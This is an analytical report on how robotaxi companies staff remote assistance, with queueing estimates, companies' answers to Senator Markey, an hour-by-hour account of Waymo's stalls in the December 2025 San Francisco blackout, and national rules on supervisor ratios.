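In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and the student reported minor injuries. The vehicle braked before the impact and stopped almost immediately afterwards. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant, also in Novi, called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the vehicle to the kerb. The available account doesn't describe any involvement by the assistant before the impact, so this crash is not evidence of an assistance error.

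Markey also asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Aurora repeated that its specialists do not operate the trucks. It listed no events but did not say there had been none. Aurora also says it records every assistance session, links each to the specialist who handled it and investigates errors. A company with such records could calculate how often its staff give wrong answers, and how that rate changes with the hour of the shift or the number of open requests.

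### What errors do to near-perfect coverage

No company has published an error rate, so the rates below are invented. The sum works like the earlier one for crashes, except that it counts every request that fails, either because nobody is free or because the supervisor gets it wrong:

share that fail = share missed + (coverage × error rate)

| Error rate per answered request | Failures per million at 99.9% coverage | Failures per million at 99.9999% coverage |
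|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,999 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,990 | 10,001 |

If supervisors got one request in a thousand wrong, raising coverage from 99.9% to 99.9999% would only halve the failures. If they got one in a hundred wrong, it would cut failures by 9%.

The fleet from the opening section makes 1,200 requests an hour, or 28,800 a day if it runs around the clock. At 99.9999% coverage, it would miss about one request every five weeks. With an error rate of one in a thousand, its supervisors would give about 29 wrong answers a day. Most of these would probably be harmless, but an operator that reported only its coverage would leave out nearly all its failures.

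The error rate also affects how an operator should spend its money. With an offered load of 10, 21 supervisors provide 99.9% coverage and 29 provide 99.9999%. At one error in a thousand, adding those eight people to every shift would reduce failures from about 1,890 to 1,000 per million. Keeping 21 people and making errors ten times rarer, through better training or clearer screens, would reduce failures to about 990 per million.

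The case for reducing errors is even stronger for remote assistance, because a vehicle that gets no answer can usually wait, while one that gets a wrong answer may start moving when it should not. Higher coverage would not have helped the children in Austin, since an assistant was available and answered. In a highway merge, a missed request could be as dangerous as a wrong answer, so coverage and the error rate both matter.

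A second supervisor would look at the same picture as the first, and whatever misled one could easily mislead the other. If their mistakes were independent, two supervisors who are each wrong once in a thousand times would both be wrong only once in a million. Checking every request twice would also double the load from 10 to 20, so the operator would need at least 35 supervisors instead of 21 for 99.9% coverage. About 23 would be enough if only one request in ten needed a second opinion, such as those where a wrong answer would send the vehicle past a school bus.

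## Remote assistance in commercial fleets

The examples so far have mostly used invented request rates, because companies with driverless vehicles rarely publish real ones. The main exception is Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, which released several figures in 2023.

### Cruise in 2023

The *New York Times* reported that Cruise's staff had to help its vehicles every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on the forum Hacker News that the vehicles received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, a spokesperson added that a session typically occurred every 4 to 5 miles and that Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. The assistants helped vehicles find a way forward but did not drive them.

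These figures allow a rough estimate of handling time. A vehicle averaging 10 mph in city traffic would cover 4.5 miles in 27 minutes, and 2% to 4% of that time is 32 to 65 seconds per session.

The 2% to 4% is also the offered load from a single vehicle. If sessions never overlapped, one assistant could therefore handle 25 to 50 vehicles. Cruise's lower ratio left spare capacity for busy moments. Take an imaginary fleet of 300 vehicles that are each in session 3% of the time, which gives a load of nine. With one assistant per 20 vehicles, about one request in 20 would have to wait for a free person. With one per 15, it would be about one in 900. (These shares come from the Erlang-C formula, the counterpart of the loss formula for requests that can queue.)

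According to Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system*, Vogt said that vehicles often opened a session before it was certain they needed help, and that many resolved the problem before anyone looked. Many other sessions were quick requests for confirmation, and a few took longer. The *New York Times* figure measures how often vehicles opened a session, which is more often than a person changed what a vehicle did. If the 2% to 4% also includes sessions that nobody looked at, the assistants had less work than the estimate above suggests.

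Vogt saw little financial benefit in reducing assistance much further, but that is debatable. Keeping one assistant on duty day and night takes about four employees, so one assistant on duty per 15 to 20 vehicles means roughly one employee for every four or five vehicles.

By the time Cruise released these figures, it had stopped its driverless service. One of its robotaxis had run over and dragged a pedestrian after a human-driven car hit her. California suspended the company's driverless permit, and Cruise then paused its whole fleet. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

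### How a Waymo request works

Waymo's letter to Markey describes a similar system, in which the vehicle asks early and often finds the answer itself:

1. The vehicle meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, even if it could confidently proceed without help.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who is certified for that type of task.
3. The vehicle keeps driving and usually resolves the question before the agent replies.
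4. If it still needs help, the agent answers the question or suggests a path.
5. The vehicle checks the suggestion against current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, which can come from any vehicle.

The simplest remote assistance tasks include checking whether anyone is in the car or the cabin is clean. Suggesting a path around an obstacle is more complex. Waymo designs its software to reject unsafe paths and tests this with every new release. However, the school bus error in Austin involved a wrong answer to a factual question, which is harder for the vehicle to check.

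Reporters sometimes confuse this advice with remote driving. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, writes that Waymo needs teleoperators to steer its cars remotely when the cars cause a traffic jam. Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving, unlike some US and Chinese companies.

A separate Event Response Team, made up of Waymo's most experienced agents, handles collisions and other emergencies. They deal with the police and the passenger, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. These jobs probably take much longer than ordinary requests. A 20-minute call about a collision would occupy a person for as long as forty 30-second requests.

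Waymo's remote assistance agents work from sites in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half are in the United States, including the whole Event Response Team. Contractors oversee the agents in the Philippines under Waymo's supervision. These agents need a Philippine driving licence and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve.

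The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that overseas sites may be subject to foreign laws instead of US rules on cybersecurity and data protection. However, Philippine agents could cover American nights without working through their own, because night in California is afternoon and evening in Manila.

Having several sites also protects the service if one fails, because Waymo's system automatically moves the work to the others. If all four sites had equal numbers of agents, losing one would increase the work for each remaining agent by a third until Waymo brought in more people.

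Certification limits which requests each agent can take, so the total headcount overstates how interchangeable the agents are. Suppose 50 agents receive enough requests to keep 35 busy on average, and any agent can take any request. By the loss formula, about one request in 300 arrives when everyone is busy. If Waymo split the agents into two teams of 25, with separate tasks and half the load each, about one request in 50 would arrive when the whole team responsible for it was busy. The real effect is probably smaller, since senior agents can presumably help with simple tasks.

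### What 43 vehicles per agent leaves out

The February 2026 ratio of 43 vehicles per agent, based on about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, includes vehicles that were parked or charging. Waymo said at the time that its fleet drove more than four million miles a week. At an average of 15 to 20 mph, including stops in traffic, four million miles takes 200,000 to 267,000 hours. Divided by the 168 hours in a week, that means an average of about 1,200 to 1,600 vehicles were on the road at any given time.

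| Way of counting | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|
| Whole fleet, per agent on duty | 43 |
| Vehicles on the road, per agent on duty | 17–23 |
| Whole fleet, per agent employed | about 10 |

The last row again assumes just over four employees per desk, which fits Waymo's examples of nine-hour shifts.

The middle row is close to Cruise's figure of 15 to 20 vehicles per assistant. The comparison is uncertain because Cruise did not say whether its figure included parked vehicles. But Waymo's figure of 43 is not clear evidence that each of its agents covers twice as many vehicles in traffic as a Cruise assistant did.

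The staffing figures also limit how much help Waymo's vehicles can receive. If each agent handles one request at a time, 70 agents can assist at most 70 vehicles at once, which is 4% to 6% of those on the road. Cruise's 2% to 4% is below that limit, so the figures alone don't show that Waymo's vehicles need less help than Cruise's did. They may well need much less. Waymo says better software has materially reduced its requests per mile, but it doesn't say by how much.

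An average also doesn't show how many vehicles each agent covers at the busiest hours. If 2,500 vehicles were on the road on a Friday evening and 70 agents were on duty, each agent would cover about 36. Waymo plans its staffing by city and time of day, so it may put more agents on duty at such times, but it has published only the approximate total.

Remote agents are only part of the staff who replace a driver. Salvador describes a 2026 study by Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, which found that automation splits some of a taxi driver's tasks among several jobs, combines others into new or larger jobs, and adds work to support the automated system. For example, a taxi driver who finds a dirty seat can wipe it. In a robotaxi service, a remote agent may check the cabin, and the car may have to return to a depot before another worker cleans it. Waymo says its remote agents are a relatively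 small part of its fleet support workforce, which also includes mechanics, cleaners and security staff.

The number of vehicles per agent doesn't measure cost either. Two companies with the same ratio could have very different wage bills, especially if one employs half its agents in a country with lower wages.

By October 2026, Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 vehicles. Stumpf cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo aims to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of its agents. At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 465 agents on duty and nearly 2,000 employees. To manage with 70 on duty, Waymo would have to cut the human time each vehicle needs by about 85%. Pooling would help somewhat.

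### Whether remote staff can drive

Six of the seven companies that Markey questioned say their remote staff cannot drive the vehicles.

| Company | Can remote staff drive? | Where they work | Published staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | About 70 on duty |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | None |
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | None |
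| Zoox | No | Several US sites | None |
| Motional | No | Nevada | None |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | "Relatively small number" |
| Nuro | No | United States | None |

Waymo's "no" has a small exception. Its tool for clearing a traffic lane can prompt a stopped vehicle to creep forward at a fixed steering angle.

Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests from vehicles and passengers, and can connect to a vehicle only when software assigns it to them. They can talk to the passenger, change the route, restart the system or move the car a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, they can drive it. Tesla's letter is inconsistent about when they may start driving. In one answer, an operator can take control at up to 2 mph, while in another, direct control starts only when the car is stationary.

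Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency services or an employee to arrive. Moving a car 100 metres at 10 mph takes 22 seconds, whereas an employee might need 20 minutes to get there. Such short recoveries add little to the operators' workload and could clear a blocked lane much sooner.

Aurora deliberately does not let its remote specialists drive its trucks, which also means that an attacker who broke into the system could not use it to drive one. The specialists instead give context that the truck lacks, such as how to respond to an unusual road closure. Aurora compares them to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The disadvantage is that if a truck cannot safely act on the advice, someone may have to travel to it, possibly on a distant stretch of freeway.

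Motional's vehicles usually stop before asking for help, and then send the agent a plan. The agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. If that fails, the vehicle stays where it is and Motional may send field staff. May Mobility's agents also approve choices the vehicle proposes. In Colley and colleagues' experiment, choosing from suggested paths made requests easier to handle, but with a risk that people would accept a bad suggestion. Approving a vehicle's proposal should also make requests easier to handle, and it carries the same risk.

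Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are across all its centres. If they have too much work, it can bring in more people, transfer sessions between centres or make fewer robotaxis available to customers. Withdrawing vehicles reduces the number of future requests for help, which the staffing formulas in earlier sections treat as fixed. Withdrawal works best when Zoox can predict a busy period, because vehicles already on the road may still need help.

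### Why the companies withhold request rates

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles start remote assistance sessions, for example per mile or per trip, and how many of those sessions change what the vehicle does. All seven declined to give these figures:

- Waymo said that the numbers were trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress. It also called the raw number of requests immaterial, because the vehicle resolves most of them before an agent answers.
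- May Mobility said that its rate keeps changing and that the industry has no standard definition, so the figures could mislead people. It also considers them confidential.
- Aurora said that the frequency varies, and offered a private briefing on confidential details.
- Nuro said that publishing specifics could create security risks, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information.
- Tesla skipped the question, and said that answering the ones it had left out would reveal trade secrets.
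- Motional and Zoox gave no rate and no specific reason for leaving it out.

Senator Markey criticized "a stunning lack of transparency" and asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

The companies are right that definitions of remote assistance can differ. One company might count every request a vehicle sends, another only those that a person opens, and a third only those that change the vehicle's plan. Cruise's dispute with the *New York Times* was partly about this difference. But a company could publish its definition along with its count, or regulators could set one definition for all companies.

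Another objection is that publishing the request rate could make vehicles less safe. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns that tracking requests is counterproductive if it pressures companies to minimise them. A company could improve its published rate by making its vehicles request help less often, even when they need it. This is a good reason not to rank companies by request rate alone, but regulators would still need the rate to judge whether a company has enough staff.

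Partial figures can mislead too. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. If 90 of 100 interactions in some period in 2022 involved such obstacles, the drop to 6% could mean that the total fell to about 11 while other kinds stayed at ten, or that the total stayed at 100 while other kinds rose to 94. Motional says its vehicles have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, which makes some reduction likely, but the percentages don't show how large it was.

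To estimate the load on a company's remote staff, an outsider would need to know:

- how many vehicles are on the road in each hour;
- how often each vehicle sends a request that a person has to deal with;
- how long the person spends on it, on average.

Multiplying these gives the offered load. The share of driving time that vehicles spend in session with a person can replace the last two. Cruise published this kind of figure. It probably reveals less to competitors than a breakdown of requests by type or place, and it barely changes with short sessions that the vehicle could almost have handled alone.

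If 1,400 Waymo vehicles are on the road and each is in session 1% of the time, an average of 14 are in session at once. At 3%, the average is 42. Seventy agents could handle either load on an ordinary day, leaving 56 free on average in the first case and 28 in the second. The difference matters most in an emergency such as the San Francisco blackout. To judge how well a company would cope, an outsider would also need to know how many agents are certified for each task, how strongly requests cluster and how quickly the company can bring in extra staff. Koopman argues that companies need a way to increase staffing quickly in a power cut or earthquake, when dozens or hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency services.

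### No sign of cooperation between vehicles

None of the seven companies told Markey that its vehicles make room for one another or share planned paths to reduce requests for help. He didn't ask about this, so their silence is only weak evidence that their vehicles don't cooperate in these ways. But the kinds of requests they describe suggest that such cooperation wouldn't help them much.

In Hickert and colleagues' scheme, other automated vehicles slow down to leave a gap for a merging vehicle, which reduces requests for help with merging. But commercial vehicles merge without remote assistance. They request it for road closures, blocked lanes and unclear scenes, which a gap in traffic cannot resolve.

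Most fleets are also too small for such cooperation. Waymo's entire fleet of about 4,000 vehicles is smaller than the fleet simulated on Los Angeles County's interstates at the lowest penetration rate. Waymo's vehicles are spread across 15 cities and spend much of their time on ordinary streets, so a second Waymo will seldom be in the right place to help one that is merging.

The closest practice in the letters is Motional's, which turns plans that agents reviewed in past requests into training data so that the whole fleet can learn to handle similar situations without help. This may reduce requests over months, but it doesn't help the next vehicle that reaches the same obstacle a minute later.

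Sending a remote agent's answer directly to every vehicle facing the same problem would be faster than handling each request separately. If a fallen tree blocks a road and seven robotaxis are heading towards it, one agent could find a way around and send it to all seven. Each vehicle would still have to check that the path was clear when it arrived. A wrong answer would also reach all seven, so the agent's mistake could have much wider consequences than if it had gone to only one vehicle.

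## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and by early evening Waymo's robotaxis were stopping at junctions to wait for remote staff who couldn't keep up with their requests. The staffing formulas in earlier sections assume that vehicles need help independently of one another, but in the blackout hundreds of them faced the same problem within a few hours.

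On 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to tell the California Public Utilities Commission how many vehicles had stalled or when, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the commission a timeline and a count of stops in a written filing.

The city's account comes mainly from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the fire, police and emergency management departments. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a *San Francisco Chronicle* article, adds text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. The news site Mission Local (2025) reported when Waymo announced it was stopping service.

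### Hour by hour

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals fail. Waymo's cars cross dark junctions without notable problems for several hours. | Waymo |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic. | SFMTA |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. | Waymo |
| 4 PM | Waymo tells the *Chronicle* that it is still serving the city. | Mass Transit |
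| About 5 PM | Requests for help rise far above normal, and replies take longer. | Waymo |
| 5:28 PM | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance. | SFMTA |
| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car blocking the way to a fire near Grant Avenue. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher is still on hold. | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park or recall its cars. | Waymo |
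| 6–8 PM | The city receives more reports of stuck vehicles than at any other time that day. | SFMTA |
| Just after 7 PM | Waymo announces the suspension. | Mission Local |
| 8:24 PM | Mawakana texts the mayor that "all locations are clear". | Mass Transit |

Suspending the service stopped new rides, but cars already on the road still had to find somewhere to pull over or drive back to a depot, often through dark junctions. This helps explain why so many reports came after 5:55 PM.

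The accounts differ on when the streets were clear. Mawakana wrote that the locations had "cleared before 7", but dispatchers were calling Waymo's hotline for first responders until about 8 PM. She may have meant only the locations the mayor had sent her, because she added that her teams were still finding new ones. Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

### How many vehicles stopped

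Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or about 1.9 per vehicle. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakes the number of stops for the number of vehicles when it describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis.

Under the commission's definition, a vehicle in such a stop also cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that confirming this for every stop would require an expert to review each one. It adds that dark signals did not cause all the stops, and that some may have resulted from other people's erratic driving, heavier traffic or routine waits, such as those at a congested merge.

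The caution is reasonable, but Waymo did not say how many such stops occur on a normal Saturday, which would show how many the blackout added. The city's count is much smaller but includes a baseline, with SFMTA identifying 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several vehicles. The agency says staff put emergency duties ahead of keeping records, so the true number was probably much higher.

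In over 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stops, the vehicle later drove on by itself. That leaves at most 63 stops in which someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals, so both figures can be right if the number is exactly 63. Waymo's count includes cars parked out of the flow of traffic, so some of the 63 may not have obstructed anyone.

The 96% is a weak measure of disruption because a car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving away counts as a success. By definition, the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours. The total could be many times higher, but according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026 how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

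Some of the obstructions were serious. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and Waymos got in the way of fire crews at the substation and near Grant Avenue. SFMTA does not say whether these delays harmed anyone. Waymos also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand, but the city documented at least four such incidents.

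### How the backlog grew

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are taught to do. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, an explanation published three days after the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In some cases, a car requests confirmation from a remote agent before going. Waymo told Senator Markey that its vehicles usually keep driving while they wait for advice, but at the dark junctions they stayed where they were.

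The power cut gave every car in the area a reason to send agents the same request. When agents fell behind, the waiting cars worsened congestion on streets that were already jammed. Some of the vehicles stuck behind them were other Waymos. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment. This congestion could have prompted more requests, because a crowded junction is harder to judge. Waymo has confirmed that slow replies contributed to congestion, but not that congestion led to more requests.

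An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Ten agents each answer one request a minute. On a normal evening, five requests arrive every minute and hardly any vehicles wait. At 5 PM, the rate jumps to 12 a minute, so the queue grows by two vehicles every minute. The last two columns add the effect of congestion by assuming that every 50 waiting vehicles prompt one extra request a minute.

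| Time | Vehicles waiting | Wait for a new request | Vehicles waiting, with congestion | Wait for a new request, with congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 PM | 0 | None | 0 | None |
| 5:10 PM | 20 | 2 min | 22 | 2 min |
| 5:30 PM | 60 | 6 min | 82 | 8 min |
| 5:55 PM | 110 | 11 min | 200 | 20 min |

The example doesn't account for waiting vehicles being unable to send requests about other junctions, which would slow the growth once much of the fleet had stopped.

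At 5 PM, two more agents would have been enough to keep up. By 5:55 PM, congestion had raised the rate to 16 requests a minute, so it would have taken six more agents just to stop the queue from growing.

If the original cause disappears at 5:55 PM and ordinary requests fall back to five a minute, the ten agents clear the 110 waiting vehicles in 22 minutes without congestion. With congestion, they take about 80 minutes to clear the 200 waiting vehicles, because those vehicles keep prompting new requests. A queue like this can therefore block streets long after an operator has suspended its service.

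Waymo's published figures don't fully explain why its backlog grew so large. Waymo says its cars requested checks only occasionally, but even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, the work would have totaled 58 hours. The 70 or so agents Waymo has on duty could do that in 50 minutes.

Several things could explain the gap. Many agents may have been busy with other cities or not certified for this type of request. The checks may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or cars may have sent several requests at one junction. Waymo may also have assigned the requests badly.

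### Three explanations

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many vehicles needing help at once. He said it did not appear to expose a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

The timeline supports him. Waymo knew by about 3 PM that the outage was serious enough to affect its own facilities, two hours before the surge in requests. Its hotline for first responders was also overwhelmed. SFMTA reports that dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. This weakness was already known. In June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times in one afternoon without an effective response until the mayor sent a text.

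An earlier suspension would have left fewer cars for people who needed rides. The resident who saw five Waymos needed a car to the airport because his train station had closed, and other people probably needed rides for similar reasons. Waymo reports no notable problems at dark signals before 5 PM. But an operator that waits for notable problems before suspending service will act when its queue is already growing.

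Waymo attributes the requests to its confirmation checks, which it introduced as a precaution during its early deployment and says worked in smaller outages. The number of requests grows with the size of the fleet and the area without power. If each car crosses ten dark signals an hour and requests help at one in ten, a fleet of 50 sends 50 requests an hour and a fleet of 800 sends 800. The larger fleet therefore needs far more agents under the same rule.

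Mass Transit reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo and argued that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to go without confirmation. Whether this would be safe depends on how often an agent tells a car to stay put. Waymo doesn't publish how often advice changes what a car does, so outsiders can't compare the mistakes these checks prevent with the jams they cause.

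*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written by Bryant Walker Smith for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, focuses on why the jams were hard to clear. Smith argues that gridlock may persist if a company treats each vehicle as independent. Suppose one Waymo has stopped in a junction and is blocking another. If an agent responds to the blocked car first, that car still can't move, and it may have to send another request by the time the way is clear. Software that detected that one car was blocking the other would send the agent to the car in front first.

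Smith suspects that companies are bad at ranking and assigning requests when they have more than they can handle, and that this can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. He presented this as speculation, but it is consistent with the gap between 7,000 crossings and 70 agents. Waymo has also told the city that it is setting up a form of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA. Smith also guessed that the wireless network had failed or that the cars had rejected the agents' advice, but Waymo mentions neither in its account.

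If the cars had pulled over while they waited, the backlog would still have delayed passengers but blocked fewer streets. On SAE International's scale of automation, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle relies on a person to take over. Smith argues that a robotaxi that pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

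Waymo had a tool that let remote staff make a stopped car creep out of a traffic lane. Staff did not use it during the blackout, and two months later the company had still never used it outside training.

The explanations are compatible, but Koopman's accounts for the most evidence. An outdated confirmation rule explains the surge in requests and Smith's argument explains the slow recovery, but neither explains why emergency dispatchers couldn't get through by phone.

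### Remedies that prevent requests

Waymo says it has already made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to every car there. At the March hearing, its product director, Chinmay Jain, said cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

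In the invented example, an alert at 5:05 PM would reach staff when about ten vehicles were waiting. Marking the region would then remove the seven extra requests a minute, and the original ten agents could clear the queue in about two minutes. Hiring enough agents to answer 12 requests a minute would also prevent the backlog, but the extra staff would have little to do on a normal evening.

Both changes work by sharing information. Waymo can tell from the requests reaching its agents that signals are failing across a district, and a single decision to mark the district replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. The connected vehicles that Hickert and colleagues propose also prevent requests this way, but they share their planned paths instead of facts about the road. A blackout mark is easier to introduce because it can work within one company's fleet, without cooperation from other vehicles.

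It also removes a human check from every dark junction in the region at once. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop could ignore an officer's signal. The car would have to recognise the officer or still ask for help. Power may also return one street at a time, leaving the mark out of date in places.

The mark also depends on a working connection. Smith notes that a power cut could take down the wireless links that robotaxis use for assistance. An earthquake could cut these links and damage roads, and a rule for dark signals would not help a car find a way around rubble. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should require companies to prove they could handle an earthquake.

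Waymo has promised emergency services a line of communication that stays open throughout large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. It is also giving its hotline staff more training. These measures could help in mass stoppages of any cause, provided enough people answer the phones.

### Later mass stoppages

The most prominent stoppages since then had other causes, so they did not test the blackout mark, though some tested how quickly companies can respond when many vehicles stop at once.

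On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 PM, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it had affected at least 100 vehicles, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

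One passenger spent nearly two hours in a car that had stopped on a ring road while large trucks sped past on both sides. A video he gave City News Service shows his calls to the number on the car's screen repeatedly cutting off (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Police reported no injuries, but videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that China then suspended new licences for automated vehicles.

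If the police are right, the fault was in Baidu's own system, and information about the road would not have helped. The number of agents may not have mattered much either, since a vehicle that has lost its driving system cannot act on advice. But as in San Francisco, at least some people who needed help could not reach the company.

Waymo's next major failure in San Francisco came on 4 July 2026. More than 30 of its cars got stuck in the only parking area for a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge and blocked parking for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Public shuttles were trapped in the gridlock. Gazetteer SF reports that some of the cars ran out of battery and had to be towed.

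Waymo needed to notice trouble early that evening and clear its vehicles quickly, but it didn't need a blackout mark. The mayor wrote that its cars were already struggling with the growing traffic before the fireworks began, and the date and place of the show were known in advance. The outcome therefore counts against Waymo's claim to be better prepared. It doesn't show whether remote agents were overloaded again, because the published accounts don't include the number of requests. Remote advice can't move a car with an empty battery, and a tow truck has to get through the same traffic to reach it.

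The president of the local firefighters' union told KQED that Waymos sometimes travel in a long line, and that if the first doesn't know what to do, the rest stop behind it. This is the problem Smith described, and sharing information about a region would not solve it. Waymo would also need to recognise that the cars were blocking one another and decide which to move first.

Waymo seems to suspend service earlier in bad weather than it did in the blackout. On 25 December 2025, five days after the power cut, it paused service in the Bay Area because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. It was slower to act in May 2026, when it suspended service in six US cities only after its cars had driven on flooded roads, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

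Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026 and paused service at around 11 AM. Even so, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that was disabled. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams. Having fewer cars out probably limited the disruption, which supports Koopman's advice to act early. But a substation fire, unlike a storm, can't be forecast, so in another sudden blackout Waymo would have to rely on its alerts and on how quickly its staff respond.

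## Legal limits on remote supervision

In the United States and Germany, the law lets each company decide how many remote supervisors to have on duty. China's national guidelines set a minimum, and California's legislature considered the same minimum in 2026 before dropping it. Other rules cover how quickly supervisors must respond, what qualifications they need and which country they may work from.

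| Rules | Number of supervisors | Response time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, national guidelines | At least one per three driverless taxis | None set | Trial version, 2023 |
| Germany, "technical supervision" | No ratio | Vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself | In force |
| United Kingdom, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to licensing rules | Left to licensing rules | Full implementation planned for late 2027 |
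| California, motor vehicle rules | Company describes how it decides | 30 seconds for calls from emergency services | Adopted April 2026 |
| California, SB 1246 | No ratio | Companies report their times every quarter | Signed September 2026, takes effect July 2028 |

### One supervisor for three vehicles

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a ratio of remote safety officers to vehicles of "no less than 1:3", so one officer may cover at most three vehicles. This rule applies only to taxis, whose operators also need the city government's approval and must keep their cars within designated areas. Automated buses must carry a driver or safety officer, and trucks must normally carry a safety officer.

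Read literally, the permission is narrower still, covering only "fully autonomous" taxis. The guidelines require a safety officer on board "highly automated" ones. Under the usual definitions, a fully autonomous vehicle can drive anywhere a person could, so robotaxis confined to one part of a city count as highly automated. Yet Baidu's Apollo Go has carried passengers in Wuhan with no staff in the car, so the authorities there evidently don't apply the guidelines literally.

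The guidelines allow local authorities to set stricter requirements, and cities including Beijing, Shenzhen and Wuhan have their own regulations. *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes China's rules as fragmented. The government has proposed a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems, and the public comment period closed on 13 April 2026.

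A ratio of one officer to three vehicles is expensive but still saves wages. A taxi on the road day and night needs just over four full-time drivers, but only about 1.4 full-time officers at this ratio, which saves two-thirds of the driving hours. Waymo's agents each cover an estimated 17 to 23 vehicles on the road, which saves about 95% of those hours. Sidley cites a forecast of 500,000 robotaxis in China by 2030. If they were all on the road at once, the one-to-three ratio would require about 167,000 officers on duty.

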